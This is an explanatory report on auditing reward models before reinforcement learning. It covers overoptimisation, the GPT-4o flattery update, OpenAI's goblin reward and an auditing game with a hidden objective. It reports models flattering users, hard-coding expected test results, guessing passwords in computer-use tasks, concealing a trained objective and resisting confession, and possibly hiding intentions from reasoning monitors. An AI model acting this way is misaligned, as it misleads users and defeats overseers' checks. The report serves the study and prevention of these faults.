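*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to correcting features one at a time. It prepares a separate correction for each of several features, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. Each correction adjusts only the final weights that turn the reward model's internal state into a score, so the developer does not have to retrain the rest of the model.

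For a new set of answers, the program ranks the features by how closely the rewards follow them and by how much each correction would change the rewards. It then combines the corrections for the features that rank best overall. The program does not need data on which answers people preferred.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five reward models and three benchmarks in which surface features can mislead. The figures are average percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

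| Benchmark | Original | Best single correction for each dataset | Several corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The gains are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, and most of them come from the first correction. The remaining errors are large. On Arena-StyleConflict, the corrected reward models did about as well as chance.

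These are scores on fixed sets of answers, which are not enough according to Lamparth and colleagues' proof. But Liu and colleagues also trained two policies against one of the reward models, before and after correcting it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers for quality from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy and reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
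|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Corrected reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Corrected reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward model made Qwen's answers 57 words longer and hardly any better, which suggests that length bias is not just a measurement artefact. With the corrected version, the answers were less verbose and less sycophantic, and their quality was as good or better. This is good evidence that suppressing one fault need not make another worse.

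The evidence is incomplete, though, because the main results of the training runs omit confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that deteriorated in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. The corrections also cover only features listed in advance, so they would not have addressed invented quotations. Correcting several features at once leaves a policy fewer ways to earn undeserved reward, but it does not address those that nobody has thought of.

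### Deciding which features are illegitimate

No law lists the features that a reward model must ignore, whereas lenders testing for proxies start with a list of traits protected by law. Whether a credit model's inputs predict race is then largely a factual question, even if people argue about how strongly an input must predict it to count as a proxy.

A longer answer may be padded, or it may include a warning the reader needs. Lists suit instructions better than condolences, and an apologetic refusal is the right response to some requests. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it adds no information about true quality once the other features are known. They accept that length often won't meet this definition, because it is correlated with things that do matter.

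Upstart's monitor faced a similar problem with inputs that predicted age, and checked whether they were still useful among borrowers of similar age. An auditor could likewise hold quality constant by having people confirm that two versions of an answer are equally correct and complete, then checking whether the reward model scores the longer one higher. Any extra reward would be for length alone. This test would work less well for flattery, because the people judging the answers may enjoy it too, and it would not work at all for political opinions, where nobody can certify that two answers are equally right.

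An automated search still requires a decision about which features are undesirable. Wang and colleagues left that decision to Claude, then removed by hand any features that people would not object to. A developer who did the same would be relying on another company's judgement about what a good answer is.

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down which features are illegitimate, for which kinds of prompt, and how much reward each may add. The limit has to take account of the training that will follow, which can amplify a small bonus. A bonus of 0.2 for padding predicts that raters would choose the padded answer 55% of the time, but with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1, the best policy under the usual training objective would multiply the odds of writing the padded version by e^2, or about 7.

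## Why a score that passes inspection can fail under optimisation

Tests before reinforcement learning show how a reward model scores existing answers. Training then shifts the policy towards different answers that score well, and the test results may not hold for them. A similar problem arose in mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders changed which loans they made and a default model that had worked on earlier loans failed on the new ones.

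### Subprime loans that looked good on paper

A subprime mortgage is a loan to someone with a weak credit record. US lenders sold about 30% of new subprime mortgages to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as whether the borrower's job was secure (an example from the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*). Lenders had good reason to find this out if they kept the loan but little if they sold it, because investors could not verify the information and so would not pay for it.

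Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, measured what this did to default predictions. Their data covered more than 90% of the subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors. They fitted a logistic regression to home-purchase loans from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and how fully the borrower had documented their income. Then they used it to predict which later borrowers would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted a default rate of about 6.1%, but the actual rate was 13.9%.

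Rajan and his co-authors also tried refitting the model each year on all earlier loans, and then giving it the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no real forecaster could have known. The table shows by how many percentage points each version underestimated the default rate.

| Year of loan | Fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with future house prices |
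|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices therefore explain a good part of the later errors, but they can't explain the error for 2004, when prices were still rising. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, the people a lender would have learned most about from a conversation. The credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped using other information. The published article, Rajan, Seru and Vig's *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), warns that lenders' behaviour could undermine any regulation that relies on such models.

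Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to poorly documented loans from the late 1990s and tested it on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was close to zero, so a validator working in 2000 would probably have approved it.

Loan sales may not be the whole explanation. *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) studied millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders kept. Both logistic regression and machine learning models could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside their training data, even after 2008, when the private market for resold mortgages had nearly vanished. Kiefer and Mayock think the link between a borrower's data and later events, such as a fall in house prices, changes with the economy. Training on loans from both good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for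 a random forest.

The incentive problem is worse for reward models than it was for credit scores, even though reward models are not exposed to a housing market. Lenders still had some loans they could not sell, which gave them some reason to care about quality that the score missed. Reinforcement learning gives a policy no reward for quality that the reward model fails to measure.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

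Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model, then optimised against the smaller models and measured how the true reward changed.

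One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Nobody has to train the policy, and the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the true reward set to zero at the start, Gao and colleagues found that

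true reward = d × (a − b × d).

The coefficient a is the initial rate of improvement, and b is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. The worked example below uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
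| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks near n = 147 and then falls. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, because the best of 10,000 scores is on average higher than the best of 147. A developer who watched only that score would not see that the true reward had fallen.

Gao and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model would not produce the decline by itself. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any rise in the score is real, so the true reward grows more slowly than the score but never falls.

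For reinforcement learning the formula is slightly different:

true reward = d × (a − b × log d).

This peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small change in b can move the peak a long way. If a is 1 (again an invented figure), lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20. In the experiments, larger reward models had lower values of b but nearly the same value of a.

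Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A divergence limit that is safe for one method is therefore little help in setting a limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, since it did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

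The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. But the experiment treated a reward model's scores as the truth, so it could not measure the further error that arises if real raters prefer answers that merely look right.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements were used in place of the true reward, the formula had about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence did about as well.

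Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped, but not in a pattern they could describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and KL).

The formula comes from a simplified model of choosing among answers. The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and much smaller ones trained on up to 300,000 of the larger model's comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation.

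Extra data increases the achievable gain only slightly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M, the natural log of the number of comparisons, from 9.2 to 13.8, which increases the gain by only about 22%. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no improvement and risks making answers worse. The exact limit also depends on how much a comparison on one prompt reveals about others, so an auditor could not calculate it from the size of the dataset alone.

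### How one rare answer can undo a good average

A low average error on test data does not guarantee a good policy, even if the test data are a fair sample of the policy's outputs before training. For example, the policy might nearly always give a decent answer to a prompt, but one time in 1,000 give a terrible answer that the reward model scores highly.

| Answer | Chance before training | True reward | Reward model's score | Chance after training |
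|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 4.3% |
| Terrible | 0.1% | 0 | 3 | 95.7% |

Suppose a policy gives a terrible answer once in every 1,000 responses. The reward model scores that answer 3 when its true reward is 0, and correctly scores every other answer 2. The model's average error is 0.003, and an auditor who checked 500 random answers would have a 61% chance of never seeing the terrible one. But because the terrible answer scores 1 point higher than the rest, the optimal policy under a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1 multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The average true reward falls from almost 2 to 0.09. Even if the KL divergence were capped at 1, the policy could give the terrible answer about 22% of the time.

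Demanding a lower average error would not remove the problem, because an answer ten times rarer can be overrated by ten times as much within the same average. Optimisation increases the odds of an answer exponentially with its score, so for rare enough answers, the larger mistake outweighs the rarity. An average error is reassuring only if it is tiny compared with the probability of the rarest answer the policy could give, and for text that probability is close to zero.

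This arithmetic assumes that training finds the best policy, which it may not have time to do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified policy, that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect training of a given length. The policy learns mostly from answers it already gives, so it can't easily move towards one it almost never gives. However, the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Even at a probability of one in 1,000, the terrible answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand samples.

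Isolated errors in a reward model are less worrying than faults the policy can reach in small steps. If the reward model overvalues reassurance, a policy that occasionally adds a reassuring sentence can learn to add two, then a paragraph, because each addition earns a little more reward.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most questions ask the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to problems in maths, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so the benchmark is a good guide to best-of-n sampling.

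The benchmark was a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 of the reward models with PPO, a standard algorithm. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. They were built from a different version of Llama than the policy, though both versions came from the same original model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used to train the policy.

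Other comparisons point the same way:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse trained policies.
- In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters improved a policy's results largely by making its answers longer. One with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.
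- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy against two reward models with similar benchmark scores. Both policies earned steadily more reward, but one kept improving while the other collapsed on general questions, science, code and following instructions.

Part of the reason is that accuracy measures only how a reward model orders answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the spread of the scores matters too. If a reward model gives 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 to three answers that the policy often writes, the order may be right, but the scores differ so little that the policy will learn slowly.

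In one experiment, researchers took a reward model that served as the ground truth and compressed its scores without changing their order. Policies trained on this perfectly accurate version improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Over the first round of training, the spread of the scores correlated at 0.83 with true improvement, compared with −0.51 for accuracy on the kind of ready-made answers used in benchmarks. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to produce slow improvement, so the negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models.

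A wide spread of scores is also dangerous if the reward model ranks responses poorly. In a second experiment, the reward model with the widest spread produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching gain in true reward. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for every developer.

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the benchmarks by giving less weight to errors that should do little harm in training. Their measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the relationship was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can identify what suits a particular user, also reports that its scores match the performance of trained policies more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Benchmarks can still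 rule out bad reward models with little effort, but they can't show that a model that scores well won't fail in training.

### Optimising on a small scale first

An auditor can learn more by optimising against the reward model and having people judge the results. Best-of-n sampling takes the least work. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers to each of 200 prompts. The reward model scores all 200,000, and for each prompt the auditor picks the highest-scoring answer from groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. People who have not seen the scores then need to judge only 800 answers. If their ratings stop rising between groups of 100 and 1,000 while the reward keeps climbing, the auditor has found over-optimisation before any reinforcement learning. The auditor can also use the same data to roughly estimate a and b.

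Best-of-n can only choose among answers the policy already writes, though. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9 from the starting model. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so reaching 10 requires about 60,000 answers. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from the starting model.

The alternative is to train a trial policy, which requires a small reinforcement learning run and judging the results. The collapse in R-Align and the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found between reward models and policies appeared only in such runs. Malik and colleagues had to repeat the training with several settings to rule out poor settings as the cause of the mismatch.

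Using a small trial policy would save a developer money. Gao and colleagues' results give some support for this, because policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence, but they compared only those two sizes. Because the match between policy and reward model matters so much, a smaller version of the intended policy would be a safer stand-in than an unrelated small model.

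Trial runs can miss two kinds of failure, however much computing power they use. Judges who share the original raters' weaknesses will approve the same bad answers, and a policy may find tricks that a weaker trial policy could not. Gao and colleagues did not expect their GPT-3-based policies to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that are.

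### Training a policy to find overrated answers

An auditor can train a policy to look for flaws in a reward model instead of waiting for an ordinary policy to find them by chance. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking policy against a fixed reward model, while also training a classifier to detect the attacks from the reward model's internal activity. The attacking policy received more reward for answers that scored highly and escaped detection.

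Not every high-scoring answer exploits the reward model, so to pick out suspicious ones, the method measures the direction the model's internal state moves from an answer raters rejected to one they preferred. An attacker's answer is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred answer but moves the internal state in a different direction.

Using the results, the researchers either retrained the reward model on the attacker's answers or left it unchanged and had the classifier reduce the reward for suspicious answers during training. The table shows the results for policies based on Llama 3.1 8B.

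| Measure | Before training | Ordinary PPO | Reward model retrained | Suspicious rewards reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model, the option that fits an audit before training, removed much of the sycophancy and excess length. But nearly a third of the code answers still gamed the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected results. Reducing suspicious rewards worked better on every measure. If a developer does this, the audit also has to cover the classifier that flags those rewards, because it becomes part of the reward.

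One result suggests that attackers can reveal faults beyond the one they were trained to exploit. An attacker that learned only to cheat on code tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic, although its training did not reward flattery.

The method requires access to the reward model's internals and an additional reinforcement learning run. It also depends on the raters, because the classifier learns what a genuine answer looks like from the answers they preferred. Beigi and colleagues checked those answers against separate measures of quality, which they could do because they were studying three known faults. Without such a check, the classifier would label flattery as genuine if the raters had preferred it.

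### Separating form from content

A trial run may show that the reward rose without showing what earned it. The style benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) is a partial guide, since reward models that did better on it also picked better answers to maths and coding problems in best-of-n sampling. An auditor can also separate style from content in the trial policy's own answers, by having a language model rewrite each one in the style the policy used before training, and rewrite the old answers in the new style. These average rewards are invented:

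| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old content | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| New content | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Training raised the average reward by 2.0. The new style added 1.4 or 1.5 of that, depending on the content, and the new content added only 0.5 or 0.6. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore came from style. The rewriting takes little effort, but people still have to check that the rewriter did not add or remove facts.

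This stress test would catch a policy that learned to sound authoritative, but an invented quotation counts as content, so it would look like an improvement. The auditor would need to check facts separately. Correcting the style bonus could also lead the policy to exploit some other feature, so the corrected reward model would need a new trial.

### Watching the full training run

Some faults will appear only in the full training run. Banks keep monitoring models after approving them for a similar reason. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built detectors that run during training and tested them on video games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The detectors added less than 5% to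 the computing required.

These detectors would be harder to use on a chatbot. Two of the six compare the reward with a measure of the true objective, such as whether the player completed the game. For most chatbot answers, the only equivalent is to have people judge samples throughout training.

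## The GPT-4o flattery update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

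By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

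### What went into the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal was.

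The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which is the information ChatGPT retains about a user. OpenAI had seen memory increase flattery in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It never published the reward models, their weights or a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

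### What the checks showed

OpenAI evaluated the trained model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Small trial with users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on sessions with the model | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |
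| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no problem |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged it, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

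The update had good results, but a few testers had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial results deserved less weight than they got, because they were not independent of the new reward. OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for answers that earn a thumbs-up, then judged the trial partly by thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both measures. The trial was like a successful back-test of a credit model built to predict the wrong outcome, which here was users' immediate approval. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not come from a fixed set of questions or from users' approval.

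OpenAI said it would block releases over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the trial results were good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations. In the April account, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction carried more weight. That would change the reward, but OpenAI did not promise in either account to test the reward signals before training on them.

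### Two acceptable signals with a bad sum

A developer can approve two reward signals separately and still end up rewarding flattery. Suppose a user wants to quit a job to pursue a weak business idea. One answer points out the weakness and the other praises the idea. These scores are invented, and the last column is the flattering answer's score minus the honest one's.

| Reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Difference |
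|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 2.00 | 1.60 | −0.40 |
| Feedback signal | 1.00 | 1.80 | +0.80 |
| 75% primary, 25% feedback | 1.75 | 1.65 | −0.10 |
| 60% primary, 40% feedback | 1.60 | 1.68 | +0.08 |

Suppose the auditor allows any single signal to add at most 1 point for flattery, reasoning that user feedback will always reward some flattery and that the primary signal can offset it. Both signals pass, but the flattering answer still wins whenever the feedback signal has more than a third of the weight.

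Training would magnify the change. With a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1, the best policy under the primary signal alone would divide the starting model's odds of giving the flattering answer by about 55. The best policy under the 60–40 mix would multiply those odds by about 2.2.

The result depends on how spread out each signal's scores are, as well as on the weights. If the developer retrained the feedback signal and all its score differences doubled, the flattering answer would win even with 25% of the weight on feedback. An auditor therefore has to test the exact signals and weights that the training run will use, and test them again if either changes. OpenAI has not said whether it combines its signals by addition, so this example only illustrates the kind of failure it described.

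### What an audit before training could have caught

Since the reward models are secret, any answer is an inference from OpenAI's accounts.

A flattery test on the thumbs signal alone, using counterfactual rewrites, would probably have found a bonus for agreeing with the user. But an auditor might have accepted a modest bonus because the signal was useful for identifying bad answers. An auditor who instead examined the reasons for individual score differences might also have accepted the bonus, and would have found it only by happening to pick pairs in which one answer flattered the user.

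Testing the weighted sum of reward signals would have had a better chance of catching the flattery. OpenAI often tests changes to its training separately, then combines them and evaluates the finished model. An auditor could have scored the same honest and flattering answers under the old and new sums without training a model. A large drop in the penalty for flattery would have been a much more specific warning than a tester's feeling that the model was off. The test could still have missed any effect of memory unless some prompts included remembered details about the user.

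A short trial of reinforcement learning would not have helped by itself. OpenAI had the fully trained policy and still missed the flattery because none of its tests measured it. An audit would have helped mainly by making someone list flattery as a fault beforehand. That would not have taken much foresight, given the Model Spec and OpenAI's internal discussions.

OpenAI might have found the problem earlier if it had written down what each signal was for. If the thumbs signal was meant to catch bad answers, a reviewer could have asked why it rewarded thumbs-ups as well as penalising thumbs-downs. If OpenAI had recorded that the primary signal restrained flattery, it would have had a reason to revalidate the reward before weakening that signal.

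Written purposes would also make a quick screening test possible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that describes a value, such as a quality that a judge might reward, and asks a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a policy is to become more sycophantic if the reward gives that value too much weight. The language model must also explain how this would happen and say whether an answer could satisfy the value without being sycophantic. "Users like the answer" would presumably get a high rating. The ratings are only predictions, but they could help an auditor decide which signals to test first.

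OpenAI's testers, like JPMorgan's model reviewers, noticed a weakness but lacked the influence that effective challenge requires. Yet even a reviewer with the power to stop the release might have approved the update if the trial results were good and the only evidence against it was the testers' unease. A veto would have been more useful if OpenAI had set a written limit on flattery and a test had shown that the update exceeded it.

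### Faulty rewards that developers found later

OpenAI later traced a stranger habit, the use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins, to a single reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had trained its models to adopt a playful "Nerdy" personality if a user selected it, and that the reward for this style also favoured those metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but OpenAI found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4.

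The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those with and without creature words for the same problems. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins unusually often. An auditor therefore can't treat a reward as low-risk just because the developer will use it for only a small share of conversations.

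A developer could run OpenAI's comparison before training, but would first have to suspect the word "goblin" and have enough answers containing it. Flattery was much easier to anticipate.

Anthropic found a more serious fault in training tasks that had already passed a check. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tasks in which the model operates a simulated computer. A few showed a login screen but supplied no password, so they rewarded the model for guessing common passwords. On new tasks of the same kind without that fault, every Claude model tested tried to obtain credentials every time. When Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks, it found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed those tasks from future training runs until it could improve them.

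Anthropic had tried to find such exploits before training, but it had used older models that were too weak to find some of them, and it had not rechecked old tasks after improving its checks. These faults were in the tasks and may not have involved a learned reward model. But an audit of a reward model could fail in the same way if its trial policy were much weaker than the real one, or if the developer kept relying on an old approval. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can find more of the exploits if they get much more computing time and better instructions.

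Some faults concern which text the reward is based on. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for accidentally letting its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, affect their reward. Developers often avoid this because a model could learn to hide bad intentions from anyone monitoring its reasoning. Redwood did not think the mistakes were typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company relied little on such monitoring. A flattery test would not detect this kind of fault, but checking the code against a record of which text each reward signal uses could.

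### How developers measure flattery now

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), by August 2025 the company was scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast version were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

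The results from real users are reassuring because those conversations were not a fixed test set. But OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scorer for testing and training. If it did, the policy could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a language model to classify about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked for personal advice. The model checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and was frank. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. An audit that used only single questions could therefore underestimate sycophancy.

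For a tougher test, Anthropic used conversations, shared by users through its feedback buttons, in which an older model had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as the new model's own, and graded how it continued. This is a safer use of thumbs data than OpenAI's, because the ratings help to find test cases and are not used to reward popular answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship advice. Anthropic had added training data aimed at this problem but had changed other things too, so it could not say how much the data helped. The grader was one of Anthropic's own models, and people checked only a small subset of its judgements.

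In Anthropic's broader pre-release tests, an AI investigator puts each model through about 4,100 sessions and another model scores its behaviour. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. A separate "wet blanket" score measures the opposite fault, an overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more of a wet blanket. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models and more of a wet blanket than Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that reducing flattery caused the change in tone, but a developer who measured only flattery would have missed that change.

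## What an outside auditor needs to see

OpenAI and Anthropic found the causes of the goblins and the password guessing by examining their own training, while outsiders could only read the results. The best evidence of how much an auditor's access matters is an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever reward models supposedly favour, and to conceal that aim. They first trained it on synthetic documents that attributed 52 biases to reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training, including reinforcement learning, then taught it to exploit the biases and avoid disclosing them.

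Four teams that did not know about the model's hidden aim had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the aim. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts meant to expose the aim, and used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal activity.

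The training data included the documents about the biases, so a good search could find much of the explanation in plain English. Because the three successful teams had both the data and the weights, the game doesn't show which they needed more. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill as the reason for the results.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used a language model to count how many biases each answer exploited, and trained the replica to favour the answers with the highest counts over those with the lowest. In a last round, they trained it to resist Claude's attempts to extract confessions. After that, automated questioning almost never produced a confession, even when the questioner knew the secret.

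Two indirect methods had worked on Anthropic's original model. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the reward model biases in 1.2% of attempts. Having it continue a passage about "the assistant" and the cause of its strange behaviour did so in 11.4% of attempts. At the higher rate, an auditor who made 40 attempts would have a 99% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. On the replica, both methods almost always failed.

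Looking inside the replica was more promising. One feature in a sparse autoencoder was active when the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimal places, and also on the documents describing the biases. The autoencoder came from the ordinary version of Llama, so an auditor would not need to train a new one for each model. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what they were looking for. They ran no blind game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

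### What examining the reward first would have changed

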